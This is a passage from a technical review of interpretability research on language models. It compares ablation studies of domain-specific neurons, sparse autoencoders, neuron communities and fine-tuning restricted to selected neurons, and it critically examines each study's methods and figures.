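Zhou and colleagues studied six mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to only a few experts. The top 6.25% of neurons by RAMP score overlapped by 58% to 74% within a domain and by 15% to 24% between domains. The format of the input also affected which neurons ranked highest, which is why the template shared by Han and colleagues' physical tasks is a concern.

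Some of this difference depends on how often the router chooses each expert. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted each neuron's score for the number of tokens its expert processed, overlap was still 27 to 40 percentage points higher within a domain than between domains, compared with 43 to 51 points without the adjustment.

They also tested whether the models needed these neurons by zeroing the top 10% for each domain. With the code neurons zeroed, all six models scored between 0% and 0.4% on two programming tests. With either of two sets of maths neurons zeroed, the models solved at most 1.1% of the school-level maths problems that Armstrong and colleagues also used. Zeroing a random 10% of neurons never lowered a score by more than 15.9 points on any test.

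These results show that the neurons are important, but Zhou and colleagues tested each set only on tasks from its own domain. Performance in other domains would probably have dropped too, because at the 6.25% cut-off, only 28% to 40% of a domain's top neurons were in no other domain's top set.

A score of zero doesn't show that the removed neurons were specific to the domain either, because tests that require a long, exact output are fragile. Qwen3 also scored below 1% on both programming tests when the researchers removed a random 25% of its neurons.

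A single score can be misleading. For example, removing the medical neurons from Qwen1.5 raised its accuracy on PubMedQA, a test with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe", from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of 500 questions. The ablation made it choose other answers more often, and it then missed every question whose correct answer was "maybe". In the other five models, removing medical neurons lowered the score by 5 to 38 points.

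The study also tests pruning, which removes neurons that matter little to any domain. One version adds up each neuron's RAMP scores over eleven domains, and the other uses its highest relative score in any of them. With a quarter of the neurons inside the experts removed, the models kept 90% to 98% of their original performance. Removing half reduced memory use by 36% to 43%, but performance fell to 44% to 88% of the original, depending on the model and version.

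An existing method that removes whole experts averaged 69.0 over eleven tests on GLM-4.7-Flash with a quarter removed, slightly below the better version's 71.9. On Qwen3 with half removed, it did better (60.8 against 52.7).

When Zhou and colleagues removed half of Qwen3's neurons, the choice of domains used to rank the neurons strongly affected what the model could still do. It solved 4% of the problems in one programming test when they ranked neurons on all eleven domains, and 66.8% when they used only five that involve writing free-form answers. Knowing which neurons matter to a domain can evidently help preserve a smaller model's ability in that domain, even if those neurons also matter to other domains.

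### Why the three studies seem to disagree

| | Armstrong and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Academic subjects; languages and code | Language; formal, physical and social reasoning | Chat, maths, medicine, Chinese, code |
| Models | Three dense, 1.5–7 billion parameters | Six dense, 24–123 billion | Six mixture-of-experts, about 7–35 billion |
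| What the score measures | Share of activity in one domain | Effect on the choice between two answers | Size of the contribution in one domain |
| Neurons ablated | Top 2% | Top 0.1% | Top 10% |
| Replacement | Zero | Swapped activation | Zero |
| Damage in other domains | Measured | Measured | Not measured |

Much of the disagreement comes from treating exclusive activity and importance as the same thing. A neuron with 28% of its activity in biomedicine and 24% in each of three other subjects falls far below the 60% cut-off. It could still be essential for biomedical questions if later layers depend on that small difference, and attribution patching would then rank it highly. So the absence of exclusive subject neurons doesn't contradict the selective damage that Han and colleagues found.

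The two studies also separate domains differently. Armstrong and colleagues averaged activity over the whole text of a question, which mainly captures its topic. Questions about anatomy and history differ in topic, but answering them may involve the same operation, recalling a fact. Han and colleagues measured neurons just before the answer, on pairs of prompts with the same topic but different answers, so their method captures the computation and largely excludes the topic. The two studies agree where they can be compared directly. Armstrong and colleagues found that code neurons also support maths, and Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and code tasks share many of their important neurons.

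Thresholds also matter, because taking the top 6.25% of neurons always selects some, while requiring a 60% share may select none. The overlap figures are calculated differently too. Zhou and colleagues divide the number of shared neurons by the size of one set, while Han and colleagues divide it by the number of neurons that appear in at least one of the two sets. By Han and colleagues' measure, the 58–74% becomes about 41–59%, and the 15–24% becomes about 8–14%. These are still much higher than Han and colleagues' 12.9% and 3.0%, respectively, but two samples of similar medical texts are also more alike than two different reasoning tasks.

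Model size could explain some of the disagreement, since the smallest model in Han and colleagues' main analysis is more than three times as large as the largest one that Armstrong and colleagues tested. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because OLMoE, the smallest model in Zhou and colleagues' study, has only about 7 billion parameters but shows one of the clearest differences between domains. Nobody has yet applied all three scores to the same model and measured a full damage matrix for each, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

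The only real conflict is over why neurons specialise. Armstrong and colleagues argue that they do so only where domains use different tokens. Zhou and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the 6 to 11 tokens found in every sample of every domain, and the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap was still 74% to 91% of its original size. A token's context must therefore matter too, at least for how much neurons contribute. Different vocabularies may still be necessary for a neuron to become almost exclusive to one domain.

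### Which domains have neurons of their own?

The evidence that ablation harms only the neurons' own domain is strongest for Spanish, Chinese and code. Some neurons are active mostly on one of these, and ablating a small set of them severely harms the model on that domain but has almost no effect on the other languages tested. The evidence is weaker for English, where the damage builds up more slowly as more neurons are removed, which suggests that English is spread more widely through the network. Code neurons are specific to code only in comparison with natural languages, since maths also depends on them. These findings come from three fairly small models, and CRANE's results for Llama-2 7B show that neurons important to one language can also be important to others.

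Grammar, formal reasoning and physical reasoning have their own neurons only in the sense that the neurons that most affect one task also affect related tasks and have much less influence on unrelated ones. No one has shown that these neurons are inactive during unrelated tasks. The evidence suggests the same for social reasoning but is too weak to rely on.

In the models tested, no neurons are exclusive to one academic subject, and the damage from ablating a subject's most selective neurons is only loosely tied to that subject. In most of the mixture-of-experts models, performance in medicine depends heavily on the top medical neurons, but whether other domains depend on them equally is unknown. It is also unknown whether other domains depend equally on the neurons that *MMNeuron* identified for visual domains such as medical images and satellite pictures. Ablating those neurons did little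 harm even to their own domain.

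## Is a single neuron the right unit to study?

The searches covered so far score neurons one at a time, which treats each neuron as a natural unit of the model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red. Real networks fall short of this ideal, and one explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across several neurons. Each neuron then helps represent several features, so a "medical neuron" may also respond to text about football or tax law.

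### Three topics in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three topics. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart.

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Medicine score | Football score | Tax score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Medicine and football | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

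A later layer can compute each topic's score by multiplying the two activations by the topic's own pair of numbers and adding the results. If it then turns negative scores into zero, it correctly identifies the topic of any text that has only one. An article about a footballer's knee operation is harder to identify, because each of its two topics gets only half its usual score. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, five features shared two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon, when each feature was absent 90% of the time. When each was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four and dropped the least important.

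Neuron A looks like the medical neuron, since only medicine gives it a positive activation. Setting it to zero reduces the medicine score to 0, but it also lowers the football and tax scores from 1 to 0.75.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons had activations of 1 and 1 on medicine, and 1 and −1 on football, both would respond to both topics, yet a later layer could separate the topics without interference. The online essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* therefore distinguishes the two ideas. It also cites a finding that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half the variance in activation for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%. Some of the other neurons may be simple but badly explained.

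### Learning other units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to break a model's internal vectors into more interpretable features. Given a vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one position, it computes

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j) \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, $e_j$ determines what the feature detects, and $d_j$ is its direction in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training also sets the constants $b_j$ and $c$. The formula closely resembles that of a feedforward layer, but an SAE usually has many more units than $x$ has coordinates, and training keeps most of them at zero. A common training objective is to minimise

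$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Other versions keep only the $k$ strongest features, or set a feature to zero when it falls below a learned threshold. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses both of these versions to study how multilingual models commit to a language. Only hundreds of features, out of tens or hundreds of thousands, are active at a time, so there are far fewer to inspect.

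In the two-neuron example, an SAE could use the three topic directions as its features. It would rebuild the medical text's vector exactly, with strengths of 1, 0 and 0. For the knee operation, the strengths would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the reconstruction would be half as long as the original vector, leaving the other half as reconstruction error.

This error is substantial in real models. The SAEs that Ye and colleagues tested explained 70% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 59% in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. If part of what a model represents about medicine is in the remainder, no list of features will include it. Training SAEs also takes a lot of compute, because each layer of each model needs its own. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests SAE features in only one of its five main models, since the other four would have required 108 new SAEs.

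### Is the extra training worth it?

Ye and colleagues compared neurons with learned features on SAEBench, a set of automatic tests designed for SAEs. The table gives some of their results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The second column shows results using only the ten most active neurons on each token, and the last shows a baseline with random weights.

| Measure | All neurons | Ten most active | SAE features | Random weights |
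|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a short description | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Identifying a property such as sentiment | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Splitting one simple concept over several units (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Separating correlated concepts, such as gender and profession | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Variance explained | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 1.000 |

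Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer only a limited advantage. This is fair on the first two measures, but random weights come close to the trained neurons on both, so these measures are weak evidence that either kind of unit is good. The SAE's lead is largest in separating correlated concepts, which is close to what a search for domains requires, though the researchers warn that this measure is highly unstable. Keeping only ten neurons per token makes the neurons almost as easy to describe as SAE features, but loses 84% of the variance.

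One of the researchers also inspected 50 neurons and 50 SAE features without knowing their origin. Most units of both kinds had no clear pattern (36 neurons and 35 SAE features), while eight neurons and nine SAE features responded to a recognisable concept.

### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

Ye and colleagues then looked at a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict a feedforward layer's output from its input. Two-thirds of the transcoder's features wrote in directions unlike any neuron's output vector. The researchers could not tell whether the transcoder had separated mixed neurons into their parts or invented features that the model doesn't use.

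In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders, treating each gated neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative ones. Features that closely matched a single neuron were a minority, but they fired more than ten times as often as the others. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. Ye and colleagues counted each feature once, so their count doesn't reflect this difference in how often features fire.

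The features without a matching neuron were also less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. Of the million features in the largest transcoder, about 22,000 reappeared in the other transcoder of its pair, and nearly half of those matched neurons. A "medical feature" that disappears when someone retrains the transcoder is a poor basis for claims about the model.

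Learned features did outperform neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected the phrase, then looked at the text that activated each one most. The feature fired on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Many technical terms, such as "blood pressure", are two-word phrases like these. In another example, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons when translating the Russian word for "red", and the transcoder combined neurons into a cleaner "red" feature.

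They also found that the texts that activated a neuron most strongly had about as much in common as those for a transcoder feature, but texts sampled from the neuron's whole range of activations were noticeably more mixed. LAPE's threshold of zero includes the range in which neurons are least specific, so a higher threshold might identify more clearly domain-specific neurons from the same recordings.

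### About two hundred neurons for verb agreement

Even if single neurons are hard to label, a small set of them might control a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this with subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 feedforward neurons. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". They scored the neurons with a relative of attribution patching, kept the highest-scoring ones and set all the others to their average activation. They then computed

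$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb form, measured as a difference in logits. $M$ is the intact model, $C$ the model with only the selected neurons working normally, and $\varnothing$ the model with every neuron at its average. If these gave preferences of 4.0, 3.6 and 0, for example, faithfulness would be 0.9.

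Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons achieved almost perfect faithfulness, and that ablating them removed nearly all of the preference. They needed about as many SAE features to do as well. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the coordinates of the layer's output, which don't correspond to individual neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many of these coordinates as neurons.

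Two hundred neurons were enough only in a narrow sense. The other neurons still supplied their average contributions, so the selected ones had to represent only the difference between singular and plural. The sentences also followed four fixed templates. A domain such as medicine involves thousands of distinctions, and the same small set of neurons may not handle them all.

In the paper's second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model relied on neurons that they could group under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made it name the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made it name the state instead of the capital for most of 50 similar questions. However, the researchers chose the 23 neurons in the Dallas example by hand from 257 with high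 scores, and changing the group labelled "state" didn't alter the model's top answer.

### Searching for groups without choosing a task

Arora and colleagues started from behaviours they had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead looked for groups of neurons that often work together, and only then asked what the groups do. Their method, applied to Llama-3.1-8B, has four steps:

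1. For each of ten million text excerpts, estimate every neuron's effect on the model's top prediction by multiplying its activation by a gradient. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network into tightly linked "communities" of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test the communities on new excerpts. Removing a community must clearly change the prediction, and keeping it while removing almost all other neurons in the same layers must largely preserve it.

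One community has six neurons in six layers and, after the word "an", promotes words that begin with a vowel. The researchers measured its effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers (these six and four others that are important to many kinds of text) produced 0.053.

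With the rest of those layers switched off, removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference because the other five compensated, but removing all six did severe damage. A search that ablated neurons one at a time could easily have missed every member of this community. Other communities are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

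Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new excerpts, compared with about 3% for groups made by shuffling neurons between communities. Only 3.3% of excerpts had a community that worked across twelve or more layers.

Few of the communities correspond to domains. Shilov and colleagues had a language model label the communities from one version of the search. It labelled 42.3% of them as common phrases, such as "each other", and 9.0% as topics, such as football or abstract algebra. The topic communities accounted for 3.0% of the excerpts that labelled communities explained. That version of the search explained 5.7% of all excerpts, so the topic communities accounted for less than 0.2% of them.

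This doesn't rule out larger groups of neurons that specialise in a domain. The method looks only at the last position of an excerpt, where the next word often depends on grammar or a set phrase. It would miss neurons that process medical vocabulary earlier in the text and pass the result on through attention.

### Does one task keep using the same neurons?

A list of medical neurons is useful only if the same neurons matter for many medical questions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026) tests both this and specificity on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. Each task's shared set contains the neurons selected in at least half of its examples.

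In the median case across five models, the shared set made up 3.9% of an example's neurons, but 88.6% of its whole attention heads and feedforward blocks. The shared neurons were more specific to their task. Ablating a task's own shared neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's did, while the difference for heads and blocks was 0.7 points. Because whole heads and blocks are needed for nearly every task, studying them reveals little about any particular one.

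The low reuse of neurons is a less serious problem than it sounds, because the measure counts all of an example's selected neurons equally. Those neurons make up 10% of the model, which is more than 20,000 neurons, and many of them probably contribute little. The few shared neurons are important, since ablating them removed about half of the model's original accuracy, beyond the effect of ablating random neurons. A more serious problem is that two attribution methods produced quite different shared sets for the same task, with an average overlap of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

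The researchers repeated the test with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B:

| Units | Average share reused | Extra loss on own task, as a share of original accuracy | Average size of shared set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

SAE features were no more specific than neurons, and most of their advantage in reuse came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. The shared sets of features were about ten times smaller than those of neurons, but much of that difference came from the selection rule, which took 10% of all neurons (about 24,000 per example) but only 10% of the features whose activity differed between two versions of a prompt (about 1,100 to 3,100).

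In one task, the model had to work out which of two people received an object. Ablating the 256 features shared across examples left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the shared features encoded the sentence template, and that the features selecting the name varied between examples. A set of "medical" units identified from similarly worded exam questions could also encode the wording rather than medical knowledge.

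### Which unit suits which domain?

The selective damage in Armstrong and colleagues' ablations suggests that a list of neurons may be enough for Chinese, Spanish and code. The neurons may still be polysemantic within Chinese, but that matters little to someone who wants to affect the model's Chinese as a whole. Neurons also have their own weights, which researchers can change directly, while a learned feature has no weights of its own in the original model.

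The right unit also depends on the model. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) examines a transformer trained to have mostly zero weights. In that model, single neurons marked all 16 categories tested, often with effects ten times as large as those of SAE features in the main experiments. Ordinary models may not have such clean neurons for the same categories.

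Groups of neurons or learned features suit academic subjects better, because information about these subjects is spread over many neurons. Groups fit skills that several neurons support jointly, particularly when those neurons can replace one another. Learned features look most useful for narrower parts of a domain, such as individual medical terms, if the same features reappear after retraining. "Medicine" may then correspond to hundreds of features rather than a single "medical" one.

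None of these studies compares the options on the same domain data. A decisive test would use one model and texts from medicine, biology, law and everyday life, in several formats. Researchers would select neurons, communities and SAE features on half of the texts. On the other half, they would ablate more and more of each until all three raised the prediction error on medical text equally, then compare the increases in the other domains. If ablating 2,000 neurons or 300 features raised the error on medical text by 0.5 nats, but the neurons raised it by 0.3 on biology and the features by only 0.1, the features would be the better description of medicine. If the increases on biology were equal, the neuron list would be preferable because it needs no extra training.

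The test should also include the single direction that best separates medical from other text, since a classifier can find it with little compute. It would have to measure how much medical performance depends on the SAE's reconstruction error. If the model still does well on medical questions after losing all its medical features, the information it uses may be in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

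## Does fine-tuning only the selected neurons work in text models?

If a model relies heavily on a few thousand neurons to process Vietnamese, training only those neurons might improve its Vietnamese with little compute and without affecting its other abilities. Published results are mixed. Training language neurons worked no better than training random ones, but training some other selections of neurons clearly beat training random neurons and even full fine-tuning. In most of the successful cases, however, the researchers had not chosen the neurons for being specialised to one domain.

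### Training some neurons and freezing the rest

In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron's gate weights, input weights and output vector contain 4,096 numbers each, so training one neuron means adjusting 12,288 weights. The most direct way to do this is with a gradient mask. Training computes the gradient of the loss $L$ for every weight as usual, then multiplies it by a mask $M$ that is 1 for the selected neurons' weights and 0 for all others:

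$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(M \odot \nabla_W L)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Many optimisers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a careful implementation also exempts the frozen weights from decay.

The other common method is a masked LoRA update. The product of LoRA's two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, can change every entry of $W$, so a mask limits the change to the selected neurons:

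$$W' = W + M \odot (BA)$$

With either method, a neuron must be active to learn much. At a given position in the text, the gradient for its output vector is

$$\nabla_{v_i} L = m_i\,\nabla_{f} L$$

where $m_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\nabla_{f} L$ is the gradient for the layer's output. If the activation is zero throughout a training text, that text can't change the output vector.

A better score after such training doesn't show that the choice of neurons mattered. That takes further comparisons on the same data:

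- Train an equal number of random neurons. If they do as well, the selection added nothing.
- Draw those random neurons from the same layers, since some layers may be easier to tune than others.
- Give LoRA or another standard method the same number of trainable weights.
- Train neurons selected for a different domain. If French neurons learn medicine as well as medical neurons do, medical specialisation doesn't explain the gain.

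Each method also needs a suitable learning rate, because a rate that works when training eight billion weights may be far too low when training a few million.

### Language neurons did no better than random ones

In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on two tasks in English and tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage.

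They identified language neurons with LAPE, and also with a variant that counts activations above the 90th percentile instead of above zero. (As printed, the variant compares each neuron with its own 90th percentile, which every neuron exceeds 10% of the time. The code presumably uses a shared threshold.) They then trained the selected neurons with masked LoRA updates, along with the attention layers and the final classifier. These are the accuracies for Llama on XNLI, with LAPE neurons:

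| Neurons trained in addition to attention | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| The language of the test | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
| Random | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

No selection of neurons did better than training attention alone. Choosing neurons that belonged to English rather than the test language also made no difference, and this is the closest this literature comes to a control with another domain's neurons. For Mistral Nemo, the paper reports training results only for random neurons, so the comparison is based on one model and one task.

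The experiment was also a hard test of the idea. All the training text was in English, and Vietnamese neurons were selected for being much less active on English, so they had little to learn from. The learning rate for XNLI was one millionth, 50 times lower than the rate for XQuAD, and may have barely changed the neurons' weights. The attention layers could also learn the task without these neurons. The random set, with ten neurons in every layer, didn't match the language neurons in number or location. The result is good evidence that tuning language neurons on English doesn't help a model transfer a skill to Hindi, but it provides little evidence about the effect of tuning Hindi neurons on Hindi.

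Mondal and colleagues also changed the neurons' activations without training them. Setting language neurons to zero raised perplexity, meaning the models got worse at predicting text. When they zeroed the neurons selected by LAPE, XNLI accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points, but the share of exactly correct XQuAD answers fell from 56% to 33% for Chinese in Llama and from 39% to 13% for Vietnamese in Mistral Nemo. These XQuAD results don't support their conclusion that zeroing doesn't significantly degrade task performance. They also conclude that zero may not be a true "off" value.

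This may be because XNLI only requires a choice among three labels, which a model can make even if it has become worse at writing the language, while XQuAD requires the exact words of the answer. If so, LAPE's neurons matter more for producing a language than for understanding it.

Fixing the neurons at typical values for the language didn't help consistently. In the best case, exact answers in Chinese rose from 56% to 61%, and in the worst they fell to zero. The paper cites *MMNeuron* as showing a 10% gain in accuracy from manipulating neurons, but that study's abstract mentions only a change of at most 10%.

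### Tuning by programming language

Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, report more encouraging results for code. For each programming language, they score each neuron by the size of its activation times the size of its gradient, averaged over code in that language. A neuron counts as specialised if its score for one language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other, so the selection does compare domains.

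Zeroing these neurons hurt performance more than zeroing LAPE's. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of C++ problems solved fell from 47.6% to 6.7% when the C++ neurons were zeroed, but only to 45.9% with LAPE's C++ neurons and 31.1% with random neurons. The neurons weren't always specific to one language, though. Zeroing the Python neurons lowered the share of JavaScript problems solved from 40.9% to 9.2%, almost as large a fall as in Python.

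The researchers then tuned Llama on one programming language at a time and counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts passed the tests:

| Language of training and test | Before tuning | LoRA | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36% | 42% | 46% |
| C++ | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| JavaScript | 38% | 52% | 44% |

The neuron method did better than LoRA in Python and C++ but much worse in JavaScript. It did less harm to the other languages, where scores fell by 2.6% on average, compared with 7.0% for LoRA. The scores are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 problems per language, so the lead in Python may amount to two problems.

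The researchers probably trained only the selected neurons' own weights, although the paper describes unfreezing whole modules that contain those neurons, such as a gate matrix. One gate matrix in this model has 59 million weights, or 0.73% of the total, but the paper reports training between 0.03% and 0.48%. Those figures almost exactly match two vectors of 4,096 weights for each selected neuron.

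The experiment had no control with random neurons. Tuning the selected neurons trained fewer weights than LoRA, which always trained 0.53% of the model, and that could by itself explain why the other languages suffered less. Some of the improvement wasn't specific to the language used for tuning. Tuning the Go neurons on Go code raised the Python score from 36% to 42%, as much as tuning on Python with LoRA did. The model may have learned something general from the training examples, such as how to lay out its answers.

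### A large gain in translation

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) include the random control in *Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation*. They tuned three models to translate text from fields such as law, medicine and film subtitles into English, and kept some fields out of training to test generalisation. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

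| What they trained | Weights trained | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 39.3 | 23.1 |
| The whole model | 8 billion | 43.6 | 25.1 |
| LoRA | 42 million | 39.1 | 24.9 |
| 1% of neurons, random | 146 million | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| 1% of neurons, chosen with LAPE | 146 million | 38.7 | 22.8 |
| 1% of neurons, their own method | 146 million | 45.0 | 27.1 |

Fine-tuning their selected neurons beat fine-tuning random ones by 6.4 and 4.4 points, a large difference for translation. Fine-tuning LAPE's neurons did no better than fine-tuning random ones, and both left the model slightly worse than it was without training.

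The comparison with standard methods is less controlled. The neuron methods used 2,000 training examples while the others used 10,000, and the neuron methods adjusted more than three times as many weights as LoRA. The selected neurons' advantage over random ones also nearly disappeared on translations of the Koran, one of the fields kept out of training, where the selected neurons scored 20.9 and the random ones 20.6.

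The selection has two steps. The first finds neurons that matter for translation, by multiplying activation by gradient. The second computes the mutual information between a neuron's importance and the field of the text:

$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_{b}\sum_{d} p(b,d)\,\log\frac{p(b,d)}{p(b)\,p(d)}$$

Here $b$ is a level of importance, such as high or low, and $d$ is a field. The method seems to favour neurons whose importance depends on the field. Jiang and colleagues call the neurons with the highest scores "consensus-aligned" and describe them as useful in every field, but the formula doesn't measure that. If the four fields have equal numbers of sentences, a neuron with high importance on every sentence from law and medicine and low importance on every sentence from computing and subtitles scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A neuron with high importance on every sentence in all four fields scores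 zero. Jiang and colleagues require a high score in every field, but a neuron of constant importance would still fail.

The result is hard to use as evidence for or against specialisation because the paper attributes it to neurons that the fields share, while the formula selects neurons that distinguish the fields. LAPE also selects neurons whose activity differs between fields, and it failed here.

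A test that skipped the second step and chose neurons by importance alone should help, but its numbers look wrong. Its BLEU scores in the four German training fields were 46.2, 40.6, 44.9 and 41.8. Three of these are identical to LAPE's scores in the main results, and the other is identical to the random set's, which suggests a copying error.

In the paper's notation, the mask selects columns in all three feedforward matrices. A column in the gate and input matrices holds one neuron's weights, but a column in the output matrix holds the weights that every neuron uses to write to one coordinate of the residual stream. Following this notation literally would train only part of each selected neuron, plus some weights from every other neuron in the layer.

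### Neurons with steady activity

The most extensive positive report is by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning*. (They describe their neurons as columns too, so the same question arises.) They choose neurons by how steady their activity is on the training data for a task. For each neuron they record the activation at the last token of every input, and compute the coefficient of variation:

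$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. They select neurons with positive activations and an $R$ below 0.10. A neuron with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an $R$ of 0.05 and passes, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 fails.

This rule doesn't compare the task with any other, so a neuron with the same activation on all text would qualify for every task. The selected sets were also large, at up to 17% of neurons. The rule therefore doesn't justify the paper's name for them, "task-knowledge neurons".

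Training them worked well all the same. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, accuracy changed as follows:

| What they trained | GSM8K | Average on three general tests |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 84.9 | 58.1 |
| Random neurons | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| Neurons chosen by gradient attribution | 85.8 | 67.2 |
| Neurons with steady activity | 87.6 | 67.3 |

The model solved 42.9% of the maths problems before training. Training the selected neurons also worked much better than training random ones in Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and on dialogue summaries and biomedical questions. The paper doesn't report matching the random sets to the selected ones by size or layer, but differences in layer alone are unlikely to explain a 25-point gap.

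The lead over the gradient method is much less certain, because the two methods trained different numbers of neurons. When Wu and colleagues had the gradient method train as many neurons as their own, it scored higher in three of the nine combinations of model and task and came within 0.8 points in the rest. So the number of neurons accounts for part of the original lead, and steady activity isn't the only selection rule that works.

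The full method adds a penalty that pulls activations towards the original model's average pattern. Adding this penalty to neuron selection raised Qwen's maths score by only 0.07 points and its scores on the other two tasks by about 0.6, and training took nearly twice as long as full fine-tuning. Most of the benefit on the tasks came from training only the selected neurons.

### Neurons that every task needs

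If these gains come from specialisation, tuning neurons that serve every task should work less well. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looking for neurons that stay among the most active on four prompts testing general knowledge, maths, code and Chinese. They also count rows or columns of the attention matrices as neurons, so their totals are larger than counts of feedforward neurons alone.

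In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found 90 of these "keystone neurons" among more than 1.2 million. Zeroing them reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero, while zeroing 90 random neurons barely changed the scores. Replacing their activations with an average from one of the prompts was just as destructive. Armstrong and colleagues set aside neurons of this sort before looking for specialised ones.

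The researchers then trained only the keystone neurons, using 10,000 maths examples:

| Test | Model | Before tuning | Whole model | Keystone neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (harder maths) | Llama 8B | 49.6 | 31.4 | 51.2 |
| MATH500 | Llama 1B | 23.6 | 25.0 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 83.4 | 70.1 | 84.3 |
| GSM8K | Llama 1B | 29.3 | 45.0 | 50.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Llama 8B | 70.9 | 62.5 | 69.8 |

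For the larger model, training only the keystone neurons beat full fine-tuning mostly because full fine-tuning made the model worse. On MATH500, full fine-tuning lowered its score by 18 points, while training the keystone neurons raised it by only 1.6 points, or eight problems. The smaller model gained more from keystone training. The larger model also gained more on a separate test of recognising unsafe requests, where keystone training raised its score from 71.5% to 82.8%, compared with 75.7% after full fine-tuning.

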